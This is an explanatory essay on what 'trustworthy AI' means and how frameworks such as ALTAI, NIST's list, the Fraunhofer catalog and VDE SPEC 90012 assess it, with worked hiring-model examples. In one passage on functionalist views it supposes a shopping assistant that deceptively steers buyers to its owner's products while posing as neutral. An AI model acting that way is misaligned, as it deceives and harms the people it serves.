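# Assessing trustworthy AI, and whether transparency creates trust

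## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that deserves the trust of the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside advisers, used the term in the title of its 2019 ethics guidelines, and other organisations have written their own. These documents, usually called frameworks, divide trustworthiness into properties such as fairness, reliability and privacy, and explain how to judge each one. Most also include instructions for developers to show the results to outsiders, based on the belief that openness gives people grounds for trust.

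Testing that belief requires distinguishing between "trust", "trustworthiness" and "reliance". People use these words interchangeably in everyday speech, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from switching between their meanings.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of a person relying on her chair to hold and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. Many philosophers would deny that she trusts either, even though she will suffer if either expectation turns out to be wrong.

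The moral philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. People can therefore feel betrayed when trust fails, rather than just disappointed, as they are when reliance fails. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on any concern he had for them. Baier's other example is a shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the owner's wish for profit to keep him careful. They trust him only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability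 to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Baier also noticed that trust is limited in scope. People entrust someone with a particular thing and give them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way *as a babysitter*, even if her motives were kind.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other. Trust therefore requires more than predictability. Employees may be able to predict that a manager will punish anyone who brings bad news, but this makes them unwilling to be vulnerable to her. People can also cooperate without trust.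 Two employees who distrust each other may work together smoothly because their boss would punish either one for cheating.

Together, these accounts give a workable general definition of trust as an attitude in which a person accepts vulnerability to someone or something, expecting it to do what she hopes. Whether a machine can be trusted in this sense is disputed.

### Trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. It belongs to the party on the receiving end, and a person or organisation can have it whether or not anybody notices. Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of what makes people seem trustworthy, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to three:

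- **Ability** is skill within some specific domain. A company may trust a gifted analyst with its data and still not send him to meet an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would have principles of a sort, but most people would not credit it with integrity.

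Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A mentor may be knowledgeable and scrupulous yet feel no attachment to the junior colleague who confides a mistake to her, and may then use the confession in whatever way suits the company. A fond but incompetent mentor can do as much damage. The model describes how trustworthy someone *appears*, and it also accounts for differences in how readily people trust others. A high level of trust may therefore reflect the other party's merits, a misreading of them, or a trusting temperament.

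Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, is concerned with this gap between seeming to deserve trust and deserving it. She has also criticised the idea that transparency by itself restores trust. "Trustworthiness is more important than trust," she argued in *What ought we do?*, an interview after she won the Holberg Prize, a major humanities award. She thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the untrustworthy. Opinion polls that measure how far people trust an institution don't help establish whether they should. On this view, a rise in public trust in AI is good only if the AI deserves it.

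### Four cases and calibrated trust

There are four possible situations, depending on whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Surgeons plan beds around a model's estimates of who will need intensive care, after checking that it is accurate for their own patients. | A judge gives weight to a program that sorts faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". |
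| **People do not trust it** | Staff at an insurer ignore a fraud detector that works well, because an older product wasted their time. | A doctor sets aside a diagnostic model's answer for a patient quite unlike those in its training data. |

The face classifier is based on a real neural network, with a reported accuracy of about 95%, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) discuss in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature. They argue that a court still could not trust it, because sentencing someone on the curve of their mouth violates due process however accurate the classifier is. Test accuracy therefore does not settle whether a system deserves trust for a given use. They also give human examples of the two mismatched cases. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients presumably trusted her because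 they did not know this. Conversely, prejudice leads people to disbelieve honest witnesses.

Trusting an untrustworthy system leads to misuse, which experimenters often measure as over-reliance, while distrusting a trustworthy one leads to disuse. Trust is *calibrated* when it "accurately reflects" the technology's trustworthiness (*Who to Trust, How and Why*, 2023). By this definition, the doctor who sets aside a bad answer has calibrated trust, as do the surgeons.

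Anything that only raises trust, such as a friendlier interface or a reassuring label, will therefore do good in the left-hand column of the table and harm in the right. People also need to calibrate their trust task by task. The psychologist Robert Hoffman has described being sure that his word processor would handle a short document and equally sure that it would crash on a long one full of images. A single rating of his overall trust in the program would have been fairly meaningless.

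### Warranted trust

A person's trust can match a system's quality by luck. Suppose a company with a large budget builds an accurate model and also gives it an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has reached the right conclusion, but she would also have trusted a bad model with the same interface. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) offers a stricter standard, which her trust does not meet.

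They define a contract as any stated or implied expectation about what the model will do in a given context, such as "the model will classify this kind of scan correctly" or "the model will not discriminate by race". A model is *trustworthy to a contract* if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she sees no risk, the concept of trust doesn't apply. Her trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether her trust would change if someone changed the model's capability to maintain the contract.

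The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure users' trust in a model, secretly make the model worse or better or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. How much trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. As an example of the interface problem, Jacovi and Miller point to a study of clinical software in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

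*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly separates the two ideas, treating warranted trust as mostly appropriate while allowing that some appropriate trust is unwarranted. The distinction matters because trust that is appropriate only by luck may not stay appropriate. If the well-funded company cuts its testing budget but keeps its designers, a user who trusted its system for the wrong reasons has no way of noticing.

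Distrust can also be warranted. A model that cannot fulfill some contract may still be useful if its users know where it fails. Jacovi and Miller describe a classifier that is no better than a coin toss overall but is reliably better on some kinds of input than on others. Someone who learns which inputs it handles well can use those answers and discard the rest.

Trust in an AI system is warranted only if it depends on how good the system really is. A person can base her trust on the model's reasoning if she can follow it and has some idea of what good reasoning in that field looks like. A layperson may not have this knowledge for a specialist task, however simple the model. A person can also base her trust on the model's behaviour, which she can observe through its record in use, test results, or an expert who has examined it. The case for transparency rests on the claim that publishing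 information lets people base their trust on the model's actual reasoning or behaviour.

### Whether people can trust AI at all

A credit-scoring model, unlike Baier's shopkeeper, has no goodwill for people to count on. Several philosophers conclude that trusting the model is therefore a mistake about what kind of thing it is.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that trust holds between peers, and that software is not a peer to anyone. She adds that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, since engineers can build it so that others know how likely it is to do its task and can hold its makers to account when it causes damage. Part of her worry is that if the public comes to see the system as the responsible party, a company can blame it for the company's own failures. An AI with legal personhood, she writes, would be "the ultimate shell company".

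Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar result by breaking trust into components. AI meets three of them, since people can have confidence in it, believe it competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. It does not meet the requirements for betrayal or motive. A motive of goodwill would require feelings, and a motive of moral commitment would require the system to answer for its actions. AI easily satisfies the "rational" account, on which trusting is just predicting that the other party will perform, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan is criticising the European expert group, which listed the technology itself among the things to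 be trusted, alongside its designers and the wider social and technical system around it. He accepts trust in the people and organisations but not in the technology.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and the assistants of 2026 are far more general. His argument still has force, because broader competence does not by itself give a system feelings or make it responsible for its actions. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) make the related argument that honesty applies only to systems that are appropriately treated as persons, because honesty is tied to trust and not to mere reliance.

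Functionalists, by contrast, define trust by its function. In *What is it like to trust a rock?*, Lewis and Marsh (2022) observe that people already trust AI, or decline to, whether or not philosophers think such trust is possible. They treat trust as a heuristic that humans use widely, and think researchers should help people use it well. According to Durán and Pozzi, Lewis and Marsh also consider reserving agency and intention for people to be unjustified human exceptionalism, and they connect a system's capacity to betray with its purpose and its potential for deception. An example would be a shopping assistant that steers buyers towards its owner's products while presenting itself as neutral. The assistant would be working as its owner intended, so "malfunction" would not fully describe the problem.

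There are positions in between. The philosopher Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that a doctor trusts a system, in a simple sense, once she relies on it without continuing to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi object that people stop monitoring many things they merely rely on. Philip Nickel argues that a doctor who gives some of her discretion to a system expects it to work as it *ought* to, and that the obligation this creates falls on its designers. Margit Sutrop goes further and argues that when people talk about trusting AI, they are really talking about trusting the people and institutions behind it. Her view also has a weakness, because designers cannot always foresee what an adaptive system will do.

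The two camps disagree partly about what the word "trust" means. Both accept that people act on outputs they cannot check, and that the system should be reliable. Lewis and Marsh have a strong case about psychology, since telling users that their attitude is a category mistake is unlikely to change it. Bryson and Ryan have the stronger case about who is responsible for a failure. Even Jacovi and Miller, who defend the idea of trust in AI, say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the *developer*. People can trust a machine in the broad sense, but the moral expectations that come with trust have to apply to people.

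### What this means for judging a system

The people in question are usually the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If they are part of what the public is trusting, an assessor needs evidence about them as well as the model. A test of accuracy is evidence of ability, but benevolence and integrity belong to organisations. An assessor has to judge those by how a firm handles complaints, how it earns its money and whether it has kept earlier promises. Bryson's list of due diligence is a fair start. She wants organisations to log who writes what code, when and why, to record the data and software libraries they use, to document testing before release, and to monitor the system afterwards. Evidence about the provider also matters because a test result describes only one version of a model, and the provider decides what the next version will be. Tests of the model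 are still necessary, since a well-meaning firm can release a system that fails.

Three audiences receive this evidence. Regulators are public authorities that enforce rules and can usually demand information and impose penalties. Auditors examine a system or its maker and report their findings to others. Consumers buy or use the product and generally have the least time, expertise and access for checking it.

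AI systems also affect people who may never use them. In lending, the loan officer risks approving a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal she did not deserve, so a model could serve one of them well and the other badly. What counts as honest conduct also depends on the audience. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss an accountant who promises her boss that she will lie to the auditors and then does so, keeping her word to her boss while deceiving the people who check the books.

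The terms for checking a system are also easy to confuse. *Assessment*, the broadest, means gathering evidence about a system and judging it. Anyone can do this, including the provider, and the result may be a score, a list of risks or a decision to delay the launch. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. A company's own staff can carry one out, though outsiders will give more weight to an auditor whose pay does not depend on the conclusion. In *certification*, a body formally attests that a system, or a provider's way of managing its systems, meets a particular standard, normally within a set scope and for a set period. For example, a bank that compares its credit model's error rates across groups of applicants is assessing the model. If an outside firm checks the model and the bank's records against written requirements and reports its conclusion,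 that is an audit. A certification body might use the report in deciding whether to issue a certificate.

Audits and certificates are meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence for people who cannot check a system themselves. They do this by shifting trust from the system to its evaluation. Jacovi and Miller argue that trust based on a model's observed performance is in essence trust in the evaluation scheme, and the scheme deserves that trust only if a system that could not keep the contract would fail the test. When a non-expert relies on an expert's verdict, the question is again whether a person is trustworthy. A consumer who accepts a certificate therefore has reason to apply Mayer and colleagues' criteria to the certifier, asking whether it knows how to test such systems, whether it considers her interests or only its client's, and whether it would refuse to certify a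 client that fell short.

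## Which properties count as trustworthy

Mayer and colleagues reduced a person's trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Frameworks for AI use longer and more technical lists of properties. Committees and government agencies wrote most of these lists by collecting principles that others had proposed, asking for comments, and settling on a set that most contributors could accept. The lists reflect a consensus about what matters in AI and do not follow from any particular theory of trust.

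### Where the lists come from

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI principles from 2018 to 2024. The smallest covered six documents and the largest 200. In one of the earliest, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues condensed 47 principles from six documents into five: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. Floridi's team added explicability, which means that people can understand how an AI system works and that someone answers for it. Later reviewers counted how often each principle appeared. Thilo Hagendorff, for example, found accountability, fairness and privacy in about 80% of 22 guidelines.

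This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, found that the main governance frameworks either drew on the European Union's list or overlapped heavily with it. Organisations that borrow from each other tend to agree, so their documents are not independent evidence. They may also use the same words to mean different things. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, reports a broad consensus on principles but no universally accepted definition of trustworthiness. For example, two companies can both promise fairness when one means equal error rates for men and women and the other means that blind people can use the product.

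### The European requirements and ALTAI

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the work of the High-Level Expert Group, which received more than 500 comments on its draft. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can intervene in what the system does.
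- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data, controls access to it and looks after its quality.
- **Transparency:** others can trace how the system reached a decision, and people receive explanations suited to them. They also know that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are.
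- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people, and those it affects have a say in its design.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits society, including future generations, and does not neglect the environment.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

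Only some of these properties belong to the software. A model cannot offer redress, for instance, so an assessor has to check whether the organisation using it does.

In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, after trying out an earlier version on volunteers and interviewing fifty organisations about it. ALTAI is for self-assessment, preferably by a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, procurement officers and the staff who will work with the system. Before starting, the team should examine the system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. It then answers questions such as whether users might rely on the system too much, whether they might become attached or addicted to it, and whether there is a "stop button". The question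 about over-reliance is useful because it treats excessive trust as a risk that the developer should deal with.

Many of the questions ask only whether a procedure exists. A company that trains its staff to oversee a model can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about training, even if none of them has ever dared to overrule it. Organisations can also choose which parts of ALTAI to use. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

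The guidelines are not legally binding. According to McCormack and Bendechache, EU lawmakers later built the seven requirements into the design of the AI Act, which does impose legal duties. The Commission publishes ALTAI as a PDF and as a web tool that it calls a prototype.

### The NIST characteristics

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, released the first version of its voluntary AI framework in January 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and takes several definitions from international engineering standards.

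A *valid and reliable* system meets the requirements of a specific intended use and continues to do so without failure for a given time under given conditions. A *safe* system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A *secure and resilient* system resists attacks and either recovers from unexpected events or fails gracefully. A system is *accountable and transparent* when information about it is available and someone answers for its results, and *explainable and interpretable* when people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. A *privacy-enhanced* system protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.

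NIST calls the last characteristic *fair, with harmful bias managed*. Bias can come from institutional practices, unrepresentative data, or the way people interpret a system's output, all without anyone intending to discriminate. Reducing bias is not enough to make a system fair, since a model may make similarly accurate predictions for every ethnic group and still be unusable for someone with a disability.

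NIST gives its list more structure than the European group does. It treats validity and reliability as the base, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy however private or secure it is. It also says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, so a good result for privacy cannot make up for a bad one for safety. The characteristics can also conflict. When data is scarce, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate, which may affect its fairness. Measurement can reveal such a conflict, but NIST accepts that resolving it depends on people's values.

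Political decisions affect the list too. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being revised. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the framework, and in April 2026 it announced plans for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) page. The revision won't change how a hiring model treats applicants, but an assessor who follows the new text may look for different faults. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes trustworthiness as "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it", and the order to NIST fits this description.

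### How the two lists compare

Matching lists like these is imprecise. NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft comparison of its characteristics with four other policy documents, matches both privacy and fairness to the same phrase in a US executive order, "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values". The *Crosswalk* does not cover the European group's requirements, but the closest matches are as follows.

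| European requirement | Closest NIST characteristic | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None; NIST mentions human intervention under safety and reliability | The European group also covers manipulation, addiction and over-reliance |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | NIST divides one requirement into three characteristics |
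| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | The European group includes the quality of data |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | NIST separates explanation from other information |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | The European group includes taking part in design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | ALTAI covers effects on jobs, democracy and the environment |
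| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | The European group makes auditing and redress explicit |

NIST and ALTAI differ most on effects beyond the individual user. Suppose a company replaces its call centre with an accurate, secure and unbiased chatbot. The chatbot could do well on all seven NIST characteristics, but ALTAI would also require the company to consider the people who lost their jobs. NIST does consider society and the planet, but as part of the setting in which an organisation manages risk.

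Neither list contains everything the earlier reviews found. Papademas and colleagues point out that "responsibility", including the professional responsibility of the people who build AI, scored highly in the reviews but is not one of the European requirements. Accountability partly overlaps with responsibility, but an engineer who refuses to release a dangerous product shows responsibility before there is any outcome to answer for.

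### Describing an application before judging it

In 2022 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a classification framework that describes AI applications but does not set criteria for them to pass or fail. It has five dimensions: People and Planet, Economic Context, Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output.

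An assessor describing a hypothetical model that ranks applications for emergency housing would write, under People and Planet, that caseworkers use it and that it affects families who cannot opt out. The economic context is a city's public housing service. The data includes past applications, with details of income and health. The model is statistical, is trained on those records, and produces a ranking that caseworkers can change. This description does not determine whether the city should use the model.

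Assessors have to describe how a system will be used before they can judge it, because the definitions of trustworthy properties are incomplete without that description. NIST defines validity for a *specific intended use* and reliability under *given conditions*, so neither can be tested until someone specifies the use and the conditions. NIST also wants developers to measure accuracy on cases that represent the expected use. Accuracy on last year's applicants would be weak evidence of how well the city's model would perform in a rural county with different housing and families.

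A description also helps an assessor decide which properties matter most. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, which adapts the OECD dimensions and puts more emphasis on testing, suggests giving higher initial priority to systems that use sensitive personal data or directly affect people. Privacy is central for the housing model but may hardly matter for one that reads temperature sensors in a warehouse. The developer often does not know how its customers will use the system, so the deployer has to supply some of the description.

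Responsible Ai UK considers general-purpose models such as large language models far more difficult to assess than conventional automated systems, because they have too many possible uses for anyone to list. Engineers who certify a conventional system define the conditions under which it is meant to operate. A partial solution for general-purpose models is to assess one application at a time. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters can describe and test that use, although the results would not show whether the same chatbot gives safe advice about medicines.

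Descriptions can also be incomplete. If the city lists only caseworkers as the people involved, its testers may check whether the rankings save time but not whether they disadvantage families with poor English.

### The double role of transparency

Transparency appears on both lists as one property among several. It is also needed to check the others, because assessors cannot judge a system without information about it. An auditor cannot tell whether a company was entitled to use its training data if the company will not reveal where the data came from. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system has these faults, especially as it changes over time.

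The two roles have different consequences for an assessor. If she finds that a credit model rejects qualified women, she has found a fault in the model. If the bank refuses to give her any data, she can't judge the model's fairness and should record it as "unknown". A scheme that averaged marks across the list could hide this, because the bank could score low on transparency and still do well overall through high marks based on evidence no outsider has seen.

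Researchers who can submit test cases to a closed model can measure its error rates and compare them between groups without seeing the code, but they cannot learn from these tests what personal data the company stores or whether it plans to replace the model. Some checks can also be done without publishing the information. NIST recommends fitting the information to the recipient's role and knowledge, and recognises that companies may need to protect trade secrets, so an auditor might see records that the public does not.

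NIST adds that transparency "increases confidence in the AI system". This is a claim about how people react, and it could be false even if transparency is essential for checking the system.

### What the lists leave out

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU AI Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A risk is acceptable when whoever sets the limit considers the likely harm tolerable, perhaps because the benefits are large. But a trustworthy person can do risky work, as an excellent brain surgeon does, and an untrustworthy person can pose very little risk, such as a dishonest shopkeeper who overcharges by a few pence.

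It also matters who accepts the risk. In the housing example, city officials would decide what error rate to tolerate, but the families would live with the errors. NIST notes that the risk remaining after an organisation has taken precautions falls directly on users and affected people. It asks organisations to document that risk, which helps, but a family that has been told about a risk has not necessarily agreed to it.

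Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to treating trustworthiness as compliance with rules. A company can satisfy a transparency rule with an explanation that the people affected cannot understand. It can also advertise its ethical principles without changing how it treats anyone, a practice known as "ethics washing". In their view, people trust or distrust the institutions, professionals and complaint procedures around a system as well as the system itself. Members of a community that has suffered from surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that meets every standard.

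They propose treating trust as a moral relationship, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. Developers would work with communities over the long term instead of consulting them once. The paper also discusses Cornelius Ewuoso's work on opaque AI in medicine. He identifies gaps in the information doctors and patients share, in responsibility for errors, and in patients' ability to make informed decisions. A technical explanation may supply some of the missing information, but it does not determine who is responsible for a mistake.

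This criticism is persuasive about what evidence assessors should collect, but less so when Amugongo and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is a relation that people experience, not a property. The patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, may have experienced a good relationship with her, but she still did not deserve their trust. The lists are also broader than the criticism suggests, since ALTAI includes stakeholder participation and effects on work, and NIST calls trustworthiness "a social concept".

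Research may neglect people and institutions more than the frameworks do. Mehrotra and colleagues analysed 43 papers on trustworthiness from the proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics, and found that researchers often emphasised technical precision over social and ethical questions. This is evidence about what academics study and does not directly show what the official lists omit, but it suggests that assessors will find more tools for testing a model than for judging the organisation behind it.

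Defenders of the lists can reply that a regulator needs properties it can check. Before fining a company, the regulator has to identify the requirement the company broke, and the company should have been able to know about it in advance. Two inspectors with the same evidence should reach the same finding. "The model wrongly rejects twice as many women as men" meets these conditions much better than "the company has a poor relationship with the community".

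The reply is a good reason to have lists, but it does not justify everything about the current ones. McCormack and Bendechache reviewed 63 publications on measuring the seven European requirements and found well-developed measures only for fairness. Regulators already work with several properties that are hard to check. *Measure*, the part of NIST's guidance on testing, tells organisations to document any characteristics they will not or cannot measure, which at least prevents a missing result from being mistaken for a good one.

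Some evidence about institutions is easier to check than those missing properties. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to record whom they consulted and how they used what they learned, and an inspector could examine that record. The housing department could publish how many families appealed against their ranking, how many appeals succeeded, and what it changed as a result. But the department could still hold consultations and ignore them, so an inspector would also need to speak to the families.

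## How an assessment reaches a verdict

After testing a system, reading its documentation and interviewing the people who run it, an assessor has to turn her findings into a conclusion. The findings may conflict, for example if the system is accurate overall but treats one group badly. Two German documents give complete procedures for reaching a verdict. Under the AI Assessment Catalog, which the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems first published in 2021, the assessor works through a written argument about risks. Under VDE SPEC 90012, a 2022 specification from the engineering association VDE, she answers fixed questions on a scale from A to G and averages the results.

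Suppose a retail chain uses software to rank applications for office jobs. The software scores each application from the CV and application form, and recruiters read only the top quarter of the ranking. This example and its figures are hypothetical.

### From risks to criteria

The Fraunhofer method starts with a profile of the application. The assessor records what problem it solves, what data goes in and comes out, how people supervise it, and where it should not be used. She also has to decide where the application ends. The trained model only produces a list of scores. A low score leads to rejection because the recruiters read only the top quarter of the list, so her description has to include that habit.

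She then rates the *protection requirement* of six dimensions as low, medium or high, according to the damage that a failure could cause.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High | A low rank can cost someone a job |
| Autonomy and control | Medium | Recruiters make the final choice, but only among the people the software ranks highly |
| Transparency | Medium | Recruiters and rejected applicants may need to know the reasons for a score |
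| Reliability | Medium | The chain could miss good candidates |
| Safety and security | Medium | Applicants could hide text in a CV to raise their score |
| Data protection | High | CVs contain addresses, career histories and sometimes details of health |

For fairness, the catalog reserves the high rating for systems that control access to essential services or greatly affect people's rights, such as those that grant visas or university places. A tool that predicts machine failures would get a low rating. The assessor can skip any dimension rated low, which saves work but leaves the risk unexamined if the rating is wrong. If the chain had rated safety and security low because ranking software cannot injure anyone, nobody would have looked for hidden text. The catalog therefore requires a detailed reason for the rating. It never allows a low rating for reliability, because if errors did no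 harm, ranking applicants at random would work just as well.

The assessor next analyses the risks in each remaining dimension. Under fairness, she considers unfair behaviour the model learns during development and problems that appear later, when the applicants or the labour market change. She lists the groups the system might disadvantage, starting with those that German equal treatment law protects, and decides which differences in treatment are justified. The chain may rank people with a required accounting qualification above people without it, but it may not rank women lower because more of them have taken career breaks.

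From the risks she derives objectives, and from the objectives criteria that someone can check. One objective here is that qualified men and women have similar chances of reaching the recruiters. To test this, two recruiters read past applications with the names removed and mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified. The fairness criterion is then

P(top quarter | qualified man) − P(top quarter | qualified woman) ≤ 0.05

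The share of qualified women who reach the top quarter may be at most five percentage points lower than the share of qualified men who do. For reliability, the assessor requires at least 90% of the people in the top quarter to be qualified. Both criteria depend on the recruiters' opinion of who is qualified. If the recruiters undervalue the kind of experience that women tend to have, the test will not detect this bias.

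### From evidence to a verdict

The rest of the method works upwards from evidence to a conclusion. The developer documents what it has done about each risk in the data, the model's development, the software around the model and its operation. The evidence may be a document, a test report or a description of a process. An assessor can accept the developer's tests or, for more assurance, run her own.

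The developer tests the ranking software on 2,000 past applications, including 400 from qualified men and 400 from qualified women. The top quarter of the ranking has 500 places. After the first version fails the fairness criterion, the developer finds that the model penalises career breaks, removes the information about them and tests again.

| | First version | Revised version | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
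| Qualified men in the top quarter | 248 of 400 (62%) | 228 of 400 (57%) | |
| Qualified women in the top quarter | 212 of 400 (53%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | |
| Gap | 9 points | 3 points | At most 5 points |
| Qualified people among the 500 | 460 (92%) | 444 (88.8%) | At least 90% |

The revised version meets the fairness criterion mostly because fewer qualified men reach the recruiters, while only four more qualified women do. A system can meet a criterion based on the gap between men and women by helping one group or by hurting the other, so the assessor should report both groups' rates.

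The revised version also misses the reliability criterion by 1.2 points. The assessor records this, but the system does not automatically fail. Under the catalog, she judges each risk area, summarizes each dimension and then compares the dimensions. In this comparison, she may accept a reasonably small gap if the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off made it unavoidable. Fairness has the higher protection requirement here, so she could accept the revised version, provided the developer had tried other ways of removing the bias.

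Her verdict is a reasoned judgement about one system in one use. Readers can follow the argument and object to a particular step, which is difficult with a bare score. But another assessor with the same evidence could find the shortfall unacceptable, and the catalog has no rule for settling their disagreement.

### Grading from A to G

VDE's specification replaces much of this judgement with arithmetic. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) divides the assessment into values, criteria, indicators and observables. The five values are transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. One of the three criteria for fairness is "assuring fairness during development". An indicator is a question about a criterion, such as whether the developer has metrics to track fairness. The observables are the possible answers,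 graded from A (fully fulfilled) to G (not fulfilled at all).

The grades convert to penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. Indicators affect the result in different ways:

- A *score indicator* adds its points to an average.
- A *negative anchor* is a necessary condition. If it gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. With an F or better, it counts as a score indicator.
- A *positive anchor* is a sufficient condition. If it gets an A, the whole criterion gets an A. With a B or worse, it counts as a score indicator.
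- A *skippable indicator* drops out if it does not apply to the product, and the assessor divides by the smaller number of indicators.
- *Alternative indicators* are different ways of achieving the same aim, and only the one with the best grade counts.

The assessor first looks for a negative anchor with a G and stops if she finds one. She then looks for a positive anchor with an A. If neither applies, she takes the points s₁ to sₙ of the n indicators that apply and calculates

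criterion score = round((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n)

She converts the score back into a grade. She grades each value by averaging its criteria in the same way, with equal weights and no anchors. She does not combine the five values into an overall grade.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt say to round "to the next integer". In their example, 0.5 becomes 1, which could mean either rounding to the nearest whole number or always rounding up.

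These are possible grades for the revised job-ranking system on the seven indicators for fairness during development:

| Indicator | What the assessor finds | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people considered | Recruiters and applicants, but not the wider labour market | B | 1 |
| Target groups defined | All groups, with reasons | B | 1 |
| Marginalised groups identified | Yes, with the risks to them, and they took part in development | A | 0 |
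| Commitment to a definition of fairness | Public and in use throughout the system's life, but with no process for validating it | C | 2 |
| Metrics for fairness | One, the gap between qualified men and women | E | 4 |
| Data analysed for bias | Yes, with documentation that the developer has not published | C | 2 |
| Trade-offs identified | Yes, and balanced with the help of affected groups, who cannot see a record of the process | B | 1 |

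The total is 11 points, and 11 divided by 7 is 1.57, which rounds to 2. The criterion gets a C.

The other two criteria under fairness cover working conditions in the supply chain and environmental sustainability. The developer's own staff labelled the data, so the assessor skips the indicator about outside labellers. The developer monitors its suppliers, which earns an A for working conditions. On sustainability, it gets an A for renewable energy, an A for recycling and a B for its report on energy use. These grades average 0.33, which is an A if the assessor rounds to the nearest whole number and a B if she rounds up. Fairness as a whole gets a B by either method, even though the criterion about how the developer deals with unfair treatment only got a C.

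### What disappears in the average

If the developer stopped measuring fairness, the grade for metrics would fall from E to G. The total would rise to 13 points and the average to 1.86, which is still a C. But nobody would then notice if the system started rejecting twice as many qualified women as men.
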